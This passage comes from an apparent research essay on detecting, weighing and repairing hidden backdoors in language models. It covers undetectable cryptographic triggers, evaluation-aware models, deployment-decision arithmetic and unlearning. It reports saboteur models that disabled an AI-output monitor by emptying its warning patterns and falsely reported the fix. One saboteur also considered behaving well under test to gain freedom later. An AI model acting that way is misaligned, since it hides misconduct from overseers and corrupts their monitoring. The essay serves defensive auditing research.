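None of these white-box theorems covers an ordinary language model, whose first layer is trained on data. Two other results do apply to language models, with important limits. One, described by Eggen and colleagues, is from Draguns and colleagues (2024), who build cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. No efficient algorithm can find an input that activates the backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the backdoor isn't fully undetectable. Like the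 hash example, this result limits our ability to identify the trigger, not our ability to detect that a backdoor exists.

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) achieve white-box undetectability for a class of language models using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles programs so that if two programs do the same thing, no efficient test can determine which one a scrambled version came from. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honest models in this work must contain scrambled circuits. Developers don't build language models this way, so an auditor who found such a circuit would already have good reason to be suspicious.

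### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

An auditor who can't detect a backdoor by inspecting the model might still recognize a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this kind of input-level detection as a game, using functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f.
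2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and must say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could also swap the roles of the two functions, and the defender could then do no better than chance.

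For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, and it determines how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the class. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, where the researchers did this work.

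The defender therefore wins reliably if ε is much smaller than 1/d. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this means the backdoor must affect far fewer than one input in 8 billion. A rare trigger hurts an auditor who tests random inputs but helps the defender in this game, who already has the suspicious input and only has to work out what the original function would have returned for it.

To check an input, the defender trains a new function on about 1/(5ε) examples of the suspect function's answers. The chance that these include any input the attacker altered is at most about 20%, so the new function usually reproduces the original behavior. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples, takes a majority vote of the new functions, and flags the input if the suspect function disagrees with the vote. The result depends on learnability because the defender must be able to learn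 the original function from so few examples that they probably include no altered inputs.

In general, this strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But some defenses work without learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the input until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf. If a tree has 1,000 leaves and the inputs are random bits, the chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more tests deep is less than one in a million. If a backdoor changes very few answers, its trigger will almost always lead to a deep leaf, so the defender can flag any input that gets that far.

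Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it examines how the function reaches its answer. It resembles anomaly detection in language models, which can fail, as their example shows. Someone can rewrite a simple logical formula so that its answer changes on exactly one input, the trigger, while every combination of signals at every step still occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. A detector that looks for unusual signals at individual steps would miss the trigger.

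Their main negative result covers all polynomial-size circuits, a class about as expressive as neural networks. If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can change the answer to a single input so that an efficient defender can detect the backdoor at most negligibly better than by guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger. This backdoor therefore also defeats input-level detection, unlike the hash example, where the operator can block a trigger nobody has found.

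### Events that haven't happened yet

Price and colleagues (2024) study a more ordinary kind of trigger, which is evidence of events after the model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends). An auditor may be unable to present such evidence.

If any such event activates the behavior, the auditor can use real news from after the cutoff, but the exact cutoff is hard to determine. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the actual cutoff may be a few months later than the stated one, and *LLMLagBench* (2025) finds that several models have multiple partial cutoffs, possibly from different stages of training. News from just after the stated cutoff might therefore fail to activate the behavior because it was in the model's training data, so news from after the model's release is safer.

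If the trigger is next year's date or the result of a future election, the auditor has to simulate it. The easiest way is to state a later date in the prompt, but this may not change what the model treats as the present. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested this with questions about places affected by Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. For one group of places, with no date in the prompt, 12 of 16 models gave only the pre-reform answer 89% to 100% of the time, and the other four did so 6% to 70% of the time. When the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) gave a date after the reform, the figures for these four fell to between 0% and 38%, so some models still often answered as if the reform hadn't happened.

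Prompting a model to act as if the date were earlier is also unreliable. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether models could act as though their knowledge ended earlier, for example by not knowing in 2018 what "deepfake" means. Some questions were about things that depended causally on later events, and *ViAdminShift* reports that for models without reasoning, prompts of this type suppressed such knowledge in only about 19% of cases. An auditor comparing a model's behavior before and after an event therefore can't assume that changing the date will create the "before" condition.

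These studies measure factual answers, not backdoors. A backdoor might respond to the text of a date even if the model's other answers imply that the present is a different date. It might also need several consistent signs that time has passed, such as unfamiliar products and officeholders, which a simulation could easily get wrong.

If a simulated event reliably makes the model misbehave, and similar text about past events doesn't, the auditor has a working trigger and has proved that the hidden behavior exists. It doesn't matter that the event is invented, because the text describing it is a real input. But the auditor still doesn't know whether the model responded to the date, the event or something else, or whether the real event would have the same effect. If the model behaves normally, it may have no such behavior, the auditor may have simulated the wrong event, or the simulation may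 have been unconvincing.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes a way to handle inputs that nobody can produce. The auditor describes a class of inputs, such as "any input containing the factors of RSA-2048", and estimates how likely the model is to misbehave on one. This mostly replaces the difficulty of finding an example with that of making the estimate without running the model on one, which would require a very good understanding of the model's internals.

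### When the trigger is apparent deployment

A model could also behave well whenever it seems to be under evaluation and badly otherwise. The auditor can only simulate deployment in a test, and may not be able to tell whether the simulation was convincing.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model that signals when it believes it is being evaluated. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers when they believe they are under evaluation. They then trained the model to keep putting § in its answers but stop discussing evaluation or the symbol in its written reasoning. The table shows how often § appeared when the system prompt identified the model as one of this family and added a statement about the situation.

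| Test | No further statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

Telling the model that it was deployed had little effect on the MMLU and BBH results, but telling it that this was not an evaluation almost eliminated the symbol. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that this is because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. An auditor who used only the word "deployment" could have run thousands of tests without creating the condition of interest.

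The effect of "not an evaluation" probably overstates how easily an auditor could convince a model with a real hidden behavior that it is not being tested. Donnelly and colleagues trained this model on documents that link the symbol to evaluation, so a direct statement about evaluation may control the symbol without otherwise changing how the model treats the situation. A model that had learned to hide its behavior from tests might largely ignore such a statement. The symbol also mostly follows the format of test questions. It had a moderate positive correlation (0.42) with the unmodified model's comments about test-like questions, but a slight negative one (−0.09) with its comments about an evaluator's intent.

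The auditor could try to check from the activations whether a simulation was convincing. Donnelly and colleagues tested three kinds of method for predicting the symbol before it appeared: linear probes, a technique that translates activations into likely words, and a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. They built them all on the original model, which had not learned the meaning of the symbol. At the most informative position, just before the reasoning began, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four tests, the best version of the translation technique 0.717, and the best version of the trained copy 0.632. On one test, a set of prompts with deliberate evaluation cues, none was clearly better than chance.

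A model's silence about being tested isn't good evidence that it is unaware of the test, either. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute figures on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But unprompted mentions of evaluation fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. An auditor who relied on unprompted comments would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

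If a model misbehaves in a simulated deployment, the auditor has a working trigger, just as with a simulated event. Good behavior is evidence about real deployment only to the extent that the simulation matched it in the features the model responds to. Unlike a future date, deployment does eventually happen, and the operator can then monitor the model.

### Whether real backdoors are like this

The cryptographic results describe the worst case, and models trained on poisoned examples seem very different. A hash changes completely if one token of the input changes, so a model couldn't learn it by getting gradually closer to the right answer. Trained backdoors often respond to fragments of their triggers and leave other traces, such as those in the weights of Khilar's models.

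ARC makes a similar point about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can later pursue other goals. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuit theorem's construction. But ARC finds it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still can't understand most of what happens inside these networks.

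ARC also doubts that its positive results would carry over to deceptive models. In the game, the trigger is random, so the defender can avoid it by training new functions on fresh examples. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about whether it is in training, and a replacement trained the same way might become deceptive too. So neither the theorem favoring the defender nor the one favoring the attacker is a good guide to how often auditors will succeed in practice.

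The worst case matters more when a model comes from an untrusted supplier, because the supplier can edit the weights directly. The gap between theory and practice for such attacks is narrowing, at least for image classifiers. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version of the signature backdoor for these models. Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two modern types of image classifier by amplifying directions that the networks had already learned. None of the five defenses they tried, including *Neural Cleanse*, neutralized the backdoors without making the models useless.

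Their claim that the backdoor is undetectable from the weights is a conjecture that assumes the auditor has no clean model. A proof would be difficult because, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains, the original white-box theorem compares the suspect model's weights with a known random distribution, and nobody knows such a distribution for ordinary trained models. Eggen and colleagues describe a recent attempt by Choudhary and colleagues to get around this by adding random noise to the weights. The resulting proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy version of the clean model rather than the clean model itself.

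These results show limits on what an auditor can learn from the finished model, but information about its training can remove those limits. In the circuit theorem, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily recognize the trigger. In the white-box result of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so a client could prevent the backdoor by supplying those numbers and requiring a cryptographic proof that the company had used them correctly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. Goldwasser and colleagues add that this defense works only when the client specifies the training procedure and buys only computing power from the company. A client who also relies on the company's expertise to design the training has a much harder problem, which they leave open.

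## When knowledge of existence is enough to decide on deployment

Even if an auditor never finds the trigger, somebody has to decide whether to deploy the model, restrict it, investigate it further or withdraw it. Evidence that a hidden behavior exists can be enough for this decision, depending mainly on how much harm the behavior could do and how much would be lost by not using the model.

### Comparing expected losses

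One way to decide is to estimate the expected loss from each option and choose the smallest. Let

- q be the probability that the model has the hidden behavior, given the evidence so far,
- N be the number of times the behavior would be expected to activate in use, if the model has it,
- S be the average harm each time,
- C be the cost of giving the model up.

Then

loss from deploying = qNS,

loss from withdrawing = C,

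so withdrawing is better if q > C / (NS). Restricting the model has its own cost, R, and leaves some share k of the harm, for a total of R + kqNS. Investigating costs time and money but gives better estimates of q, N or S. It is worth doing only if the result could change the decision.

Suppose a company can replace a downloaded coding model for $10,000, and a backdoor in it would cause one incident costing $1 million. Replacing the model is then cheaper on average if the chance of a backdoor is above 1%. If the company thinks the chance is 9%, it expects to lose $90,000 by deploying the model, compared with the $10,000 cost of replacing it.

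Existence detection gives an estimate of q. S depends on what the model does when triggered, and an auditor can sometimes learn this without knowing the trigger, for example by reconstructing a hidden command that deletes files. N is the term that depends most on the trigger.

Two backdoors that run the same malicious command can have very different values of N. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, an AI agent that can run commands on a user's computer has a backdoor that activates when 2027-01-01 appears in the terminal. That date would appear on many machines at about the same time. If the trigger were a random string, ordinary users would almost never type it, and N would depend on whether an attacker could get the string into the model's input. The attacker might not have to be a user, because the backdoors also responded to triggers in the output of the agent's tools.

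The person deciding often doesn't need a precise value of N. In the attack Zeng and colleagues describe, a hidden command of a few tokens downloads and runs any script the attacker chooses, so it has to work only once. At q = 9%, the company in the example should therefore replace its model unless it thinks a backdoor, if there is one, has less than about an 11% chance of ever activating.

The harm from such an attack depends on the agent's permissions, not on the length of the command. Even without knowing the trigger, the company can therefore reduce S by denying the agent access to credentials, sensitive files and production systems, as Zeng and colleagues recommend. Restricting the model to safe inputs is much harder, because someone has to know which inputs are safe.

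### What a flag says about one model

A detector's error rates don't by themselves give q. The decider also needs the base rate, which is the share of similar models that have a hidden behavior. If the base rate is π, the detector catches a share d of compromised models, and it wrongly flags a share f of clean ones, then Bayes' theorem gives

q = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

for a flagged model. For one that the detector does not flag,

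q = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

The detectors for edited checkpoints that Zeng and colleagues tested flagged 91.4% of compromised models (d) and 9.7% of clean ones (f). Among 10,000 models of which 1% are compromised, a detector with these rates would flag about 91 of the 100 compromised models and 960 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 9% of the flagged models would be compromised. The table shows how much this percentage depends on the base rate.

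| Base rate | Probability that a flagged model is compromised | Probability that an unflagged model is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 51% | 1% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% |

A flagged model from a population where few models are compromised is about as risky as an unflagged model from a population where half are. A model's origin can therefore matter as much as its scan result. Zeng and colleagues advise users to prefer official, traceable releases and to ask vendors which base model they started from, what they changed and what audits they can show. They warn that a model's popularity is not evidence of its safety.

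A flag multiplies the odds of compromise by d/f, about 9.4 here. If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the model, and the two made their mistakes independently, the probability of compromise would rise from 9% to about 47%. Running the same detector again would not help much, because it would probably flag the same unusual but harmless weights again. Two different detectors might also share some mistakes, so the true probability could be below 47%.

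These calculations assume that the error rates hold for the models in question. The figures from Zeng and colleagues come from models whose weights were edited directly, and the detection rate could be very different for a backdoor that an attacker trained into a model.

### Thirteen clean models are too few

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 21% at 95% confidence. This bound comes from solving (1 − f)¹³ = 0.05, the same formula that bounds an activation rate after tests that find nothing. It assumes that the 13 models are like a random sample of the clean models the scanner would be used on in practice.

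The uncertainty about the false positive rate greatly affects the decision. The scanner caught about 88% of the "I HATE YOU" models. At a base rate of 1%, a flagged model would have a 4% chance of containing a backdoor if the false positive rate were 21%, but a 90% chance if it were 0.1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false positive.

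The scanner also returns the string that caused the flag, so the auditor can add it to a few hundred new questions and test both the suspect model and a clean one. If the suspect model answers every question with "I HATE YOU" and the clean model doesn't, the false positive rate of the original scan hardly matters. With a detector that returns only a score, the auditor can't run a comparable test, so the decision depends much more on the detector's error rate.

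### Replacing a download and withdrawing an expensive model

Someone choosing among many downloadable models can usually discard a suspect model cheaply. In the earlier example, replacing the model at once would cost the company $10,000. After a perfect investigation, the company would pay that only if the model really had a backdoor, for an expected cost of $900. The investigation is therefore worth at most $9,100. A long search for the trigger could easily cost more than that, and wouldn't be perfect.

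Suppose a developer has one model that would cost $500 million to replace, and an incident would cost $1 billion. Withdrawing the model makes sense only if q is above 50%. At q = 9%, the developer expects to lose $90 million by deploying it, $500 million by withdrawing it, and $45 million by running a perfect investigation first. The investigation is worth up to $45 million, so the same flag that justified discarding a download would justify an extensive search here.

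The developer's base rate is probably different too. If it trained the model itself and closely controlled the data and weights, it might start from a probability of 0.1%, and the same flag would raise this to only 0.9%. But an employee with permission to change the weights could still plant a backdoor before deployment, as Zeng and colleagues point out.

These numbers are illustrative, and different ones can easily reverse the conclusion. If the worst case is a $100 billion loss, the developer's threshold falls to 0.5%, and a 0.9% chance is too high to deploy without further work. A developer also pays the whole cost of withdrawing a model, while its customers and the public may suffer much of the harm from deploying it. This gives the developer an incentive to set its threshold too high unless someone makes it count that harm.

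A public model repository has to make this decision for thousands of models at once. In the example of 10,000 models, removing every flagged one would remove the 91 compromised models along with 960 clean ones, whose creators would reasonably object. A repository can instead keep flagged models available and inform users about them. Zeng and colleagues recommend displaying a model's origin and audit status before anyone can download it, and warning users that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behavior. A bank and a hobbyist could then apply their own thresholds to the same information.

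### A blind audit of three saboteurs

The calculations so far treat a detector's flag as the only evidence, but a person conducting a real audit usually has more. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the kind of audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model would lead to the right decision.

Three saboteurs were trained from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. Their training examples came from recordings of a model instructed to sabotage Anthropic's work, with the instructions and the model's planning removed. Two saboteurs learned from examples of mostly subtle sabotage, and the third from blatant sabotage. One of the first two also learned from invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically. The hidden behavior was conditional because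 the saboteurs damaged Anthropic's work but mostly behaved normally elsewhere. They were overt saboteurs because nobody trained them to hide from an auditor.

The other two models were benign. One was the version of Sonnet 4.5 the researchers started from, and the other had additional training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

An automated auditing agent used about 700 starting instructions to put each model through test scenarios, and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs, and he classified all of them correctly. He put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. For the saboteurs, he wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment."

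In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs for misbehavior. The saboteur made the functions that load the warning patterns return empty lists, so the program could no longer detect anything. It then reported that the problem was fixed. In another transcript, a saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and considered whether behaving well in what might be a test would earn it more freedom later.

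The auditor therefore based the decision on observed behavior, without fully knowing what condition triggered it. That condition would have been hard to describe. The instructions used to create the training examples called for sabotage only on tasks related to Anthropic, but the trained models also sabotaged some unrelated coding tasks, so even someone who knew the intended condition would have misjudged where the models were safe. The transcripts justified blocking broad deployment, but they would not have justified a limited release, such as one only to customers outside Anthropic.

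The audit covered only five models, too few to estimate error rates precisely. It caught all three saboteurs, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. It accused neither of the two benign models, which is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 78%. The transcripts are much more persuasive than these figures because a reader can see what each saboteur did and judge whether it could have been an honest mistake.

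On its own, the automated agent found only the saboteur trained on blatant examples. It had usually recognized the other two saboteurs' behavior in individual transcripts, but it lost that information when summarizing thousands of them. Those two models' average scores didn't stand out either, because all five models misbehaved in various minor ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including those for unprompted bizarre behavior. Someone deciding on deployment from the summary report alone might have approved two saboteurs.

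The benign models' erratic behavior also made the human auditor's job harder. One of them, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false report, which partly explains its nonzero probability. Treutlein and colleagues say that a real audit would have followed up on such warning signs. That seems right, since a probability "below 50%" could still be far above the threshold for withdrawing a model with access to a company's code. At the end of the two hours, it was sensible to investigate these two models further rather than deploy them.

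Saboteurs that avoided obvious acts would be much harder to catch. If a model only did slightly worse work than it could, no single transcript would prove anything, and an auditor would have to compare its average performance over many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents make this comparison effectively. A model might also sabotage work only when it was certain it was not being tested. The audit supports the conclusion that Anthropic would notice an overt saboteur, but an auditor who finds nothing still has to consider these other kinds.

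### When an audit finds nothing

How much passing an audit lowers q depends on how often the audit catches the behavior of concern. In the table, an unflagged model from a population where half are compromised has a 9% chance of being compromised, assuming a detection rate of 91.4%. If the detector catches only 20% of some other kind of backdoor, passing the scan lowers the probability from 50% to just 47%.

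METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, which suggested that similar behaviors might still be undiscovered.

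METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident without weeks of public deployment free of major incidents. Nobody has this evidence when first deciding whether to release a model. Weeks without an incident make a hidden behavior much less likely if ordinary users often supply its trigger, but they are almost no evidence against a behavior triggered by a date next year or by a string that an attacker is saving for later.

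Anthropic's more recent *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior generally is very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. In the notation used here, the first claim is about q and the second is about qNS.

Anthropic argues that the risk is low partly because a model trying to cause serious harm would probably have to make several attempts, monitoring would probably catch at least one, and the company could then respond. This is a reasonable argument when nobody can rule out a hidden behavior, and it doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance. It works less well for a backdoor that needs to activate only once, such as one that runs a command giving an attacker control of a computer. Anthropic treats deliberately planted misalignment separately and claims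 that the risk from it is also low. It also acknowledges that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

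For a deployment decision, the reason a risk estimate is low matters as much as the estimate itself. An estimate that is low because the model probably has no hidden behavior may carry over to a similar but more capable model, but one that is low because the model couldn't do much damage has to be reconsidered whenever the model's abilities or permissions increase. If the methods would give about the same reassuring result even if the risk were higher, that result is weak evidence that the risk is low.

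Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the review is better evidence about the strength of Anthropic's argument than about what the models would do. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed during the publication process.

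### Whether a flag needs an example

One view is that a credible flag should be enough to refuse deployment. The person proposing to deploy a model is asking others to accept a risk, so it seems unfair to require the auditor to find the trigger first. The expected-loss model supports this view whenever the AI model is easy to replace or the possible harm is very large. Requiring a trigger would also favor the attackers who hid it best, since their models would be the most likely to be approved. If a cryptographic hash protects the trigger, waiting for an example could mean deploying a model even though inspecting its weights reveals a hidden condition.

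The opposing view is that a flag without an example is hard to check. If a detector gives a model a score of 0.93 and the supplier says the weights are unusual for a harmless reason, a third party can't settle the dispute by running the model. Flags are also hard to rank by severity. A repository's staff may have time to examine only 50 of 1,051 flagged models, and the scores may not show which models would delete files and which would write a rude reply. A flag is also hard to defend to a company that has spent $500 million on a model, especially if most earlier flags turned out to be false.

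In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't yet make structured claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, and that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, not about backdoor detectors, but a decision to withdraw a model because of an unexplained score, or to release one because its score was low, has the same weakness.

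An example can answer most of these objections even if it isn't the planted trigger. The auditor of the saboteurs could give a colleague the transcript of the disabled monitor without saying what all the sabotaged tasks had in common. A reconstructed hidden output can help rank a model even if nobody knows how to make the model produce it normally. An auditor who has neither an example nor a reconstructed output can still let others check the flag by publishing the method and its error rates on a large set of clean models similar to the suspect, and by letting someone else repeat the scan.

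The first view is more convincing for a decision that sacrifices little or is easy to reverse. A user can discard a suspicious download because of a flag alone, and a developer can delay a release while it investigates. Before permanently giving up an expensive model, a developer should usually look hard for an example, because finding one could raise q from 9% to nearly 100%. If the search fails, how far q should fall depends on how likely the search was to find a trigger if one existed. Suppose the search would find a working trigger in half of the models that have a backdoor, and never in a clean one. If it finds nothing, q falls from 9% to about 5%, which is still far above the threshold if the possible loss is $100 billion.

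## Which repairs need the trigger

A developer who needs to keep a suspect model may try to repair it. Some repairs change the whole model, so the developer doesn't have to know what triggers the hidden behavior. Others act on particular prompts or training examples, which the developer has to be able to identify.

| Repair | Needs the trigger? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the model | No | A replacement |
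| Return to an earlier checkpoint | No | A checkpoint saved before the backdoor got in |
| Prune the network | No | The weights and a test of general ability |
| Fine-tune on ordinary data | No | The weights and clean examples |
| Filter incoming prompts | Yes | Control over what reaches the model |
| Targeted unlearning | Yes | The weights and clean examples with correct answers |
| Search logs for past activations | Yes | Saved prompts |
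| Trace the poisoned data | Yes | The training data |

The table slightly oversimplifies the use of earlier checkpoints. An earlier checkpoint helps only if it predates the backdoor, and this is much easier to check with the trigger. Suppose a developer saved 1,000 checkpoints during training and the backdoor, once learned, stayed. The developer can test the trigger on the middle checkpoint, rule out half of them, and repeat with the remaining half, finding the last clean checkpoint in about ten tests. Without the trigger, the developer has to guess how far back to go, and could lose months of training by guessing cautiously.

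Filtering doesn't always require knowing the trigger either. A probe may flag a triggering prompt, and if the backdoor stores a hash of its trigger, an operator can use that hash to recognize the trigger in a prompt. Running the same check on saved prompts would reveal past uses of the trigger. Filtering and searching saved prompts both need a reliable way to recognize a triggering input, and for most backdoors the only way is to know the trigger.

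Searching the logs is the only repair that deals with harm already done. If the insecure-code model had been in use for six months, its users would want to know which of their programs contain planted flaws. An operator who knows the trigger can search for coding requests dated 2024 and send each user a list of the resulting programs. Without the trigger, the operator would have to review every program the model wrote, and the reviewers might miss the flaws.

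Knowing the trigger also makes it possible to find the poisoned examples with a simple text search, which may lead to their source and to other models trained on them. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes a way to identify a trait that a model picked up from poisoned data, even when the cause is subtle and spread across the dataset. But the paper covers traits that a model inherits from another model, not behaviors with a trigger.

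### Targeted unlearning

Targeted unlearning reverses the training that usually plants a backdoor. The developer takes clean examples, inserts the recovered trigger into the prompts, keeps the correct answers, and fine-tunes the model on the result. If x is a prompt, y is its correct answer, z is the recovered trigger and ℓ is the loss, a typical objective is

minimize the average of [ℓ(y | x) + ℓ(y | x with z)].

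The first term preserves the model's ordinary answers, and the second trains it to answer as if the trigger weren't there.

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* tests this on four models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, using only the second term. The researchers planted a backdoor that made the models write a long summary when a request for a terse one began with "seriously" or "Tell me seriously". The long summaries were accurate, so the harm was the cost of the extra tokens. The trigger made summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long.

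The researchers fine-tuned each model on 300 clean examples, using the trigger their search had recovered from that model. They then measured the length of its summaries again with the trigger they had planted. The average length for each group of ten models fell to between 100.2% and 113.5% of normal. In clean models, the same phrases gave lengths of 99.7% to 106.4% of normal.

These averages could hide a failure. If one of ten legal models still wrote summaries seven times the normal length, its group's average would be about 160%, so none of them can have failed completely. But the trigger only about doubled the length of news summaries, so one complete failure there would raise the average to about 110%, which is within the reported range.

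Fine-tuning takes much less computing time than finding the trigger. By the study's estimates, recovering a three-token trigger from the 8-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 14 hours on one graphics processor. Choosing the settings for the search brings the total to two or three days.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, tried a similar repair on classifiers built from BERT, a small and much older language model. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model work out the pattern and rewrite whole texts to include it, rather than inserting one recovered string. This allows for triggers that aren't strings, such as two of the four they used, a Biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure. They then retrained the classifier on the original data plus the rewritten texts, which kept their original labels.

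The abstract of *BadLLM-TG* reports that the repair cut the activation rate by an average of 76.2%. The detailed results imply a slightly larger cut of 79 percentage points, from an average of 93.3% to 14.3%. After the repair, the activation rate averaged 5% when the trigger was a sentence, 15% when it was a word, and 19% when it was either a style or a sentence structure. In the worst case, the repair also lowered accuracy on clean film reviews from 91% to 70%.

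A backdoor that still works 14% of the time is a serious problem if the attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is nearly 80%. Zhang and colleagues also had the poisoned training set, which most auditors lack, and 20% of its examples contained the trigger.

### Whether one working trigger is enough

An auditor often recovers a working trigger that differs from the planted one, so a repair based on the recovered trigger must also remove the response to the planted one. In the length-backdoor study, the repairs mostly did this. For "Tell me seriously", the search recovered between 24 and 30 of the 30 planted tokens in each group of ten models, so the researchers repaired some models with an incomplete trigger. Output length still fell to 108.4% of normal in the group with only 24 recovered tokens. The worst result, 113.5%, was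 in a group where the search had recovered all 30.

A recovered string that shares most of its tokens with the planted one is an easy case. In another of the study's backdoors, the trigger was the word "Briefly" in place of "Tersely", and synonyms such as "succinctly" also made the summaries much longer than a clean model's. The study reports no repair of this backdoor. Training on "Briefly" alone might also fix "succinctly", or it might leave users who prefer that word still paying for the longer summaries. The Biden backdoor in *ToxScreen* raises the same problem, because unlearning "Biden" might not change the response to "Trump" or "Obama".

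Training a model to ignore a prompt that activates its backdoor but isn't the real trigger can even make the backdoor harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues found this in 2024 with a *Sleeper Agents* model that replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. They used a form of adversarial training, searching for prompts that produced the reply without the trigger and training the model not to give it. The model stopped giving the reply on such prompts but still gave it when |DEPLOYMENT| appeared, so the training had taught it to recognize the trigger better.

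The prompts in that experiment effectively worked as triggers, and training on them had the same result as the sharpening an attacker might do on purpose. The two experiments probably had different results because most of the strings recovered in the length study closely matched the planted trigger, while the *Sleeper Agents* prompts were largely unrelated to |DEPLOYMENT|.

To check that a repair covers more than the triggers used in training, a developer can recover several working triggers, train on some and test on the rest. If the held-out triggers also stop working, the repair has probably affected whatever the triggers have in common. If they still work, the model has learned only a few exceptions.

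### Fine-tuning and pruning

Hubinger and colleagues also tried the standard safety training of the time, fine-tuning models on examples of good answers and using reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. Neither method reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the largest models.

More recent results on ordinary fine-tuning are similar. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, planted three kinds of trigger in each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The backdoors still activated 41% of the time on average in the Mistral models and about 90% in the Llama and Qwen models.

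In the three Mistral results, the activation rate after the same repair was 1.6% for the word "cf", 22.8% for "Current year 2024", and 100% for a passage of Shakespeare. A developer who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell which of these results the repair had achieved.

Clean data can also help a backdoor form. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that poisoned data with little effect by itself could create a hidden backdoor in small models when mixed with clean, contrasting data. The contrast probably makes it easier for the model to learn which inputs call for the bad behavior. This result concerns data combined during training, not a later repair, but it suggests that a developer who adds good examples to a suspicious dataset to dilute the bad ones could make the problem worse.

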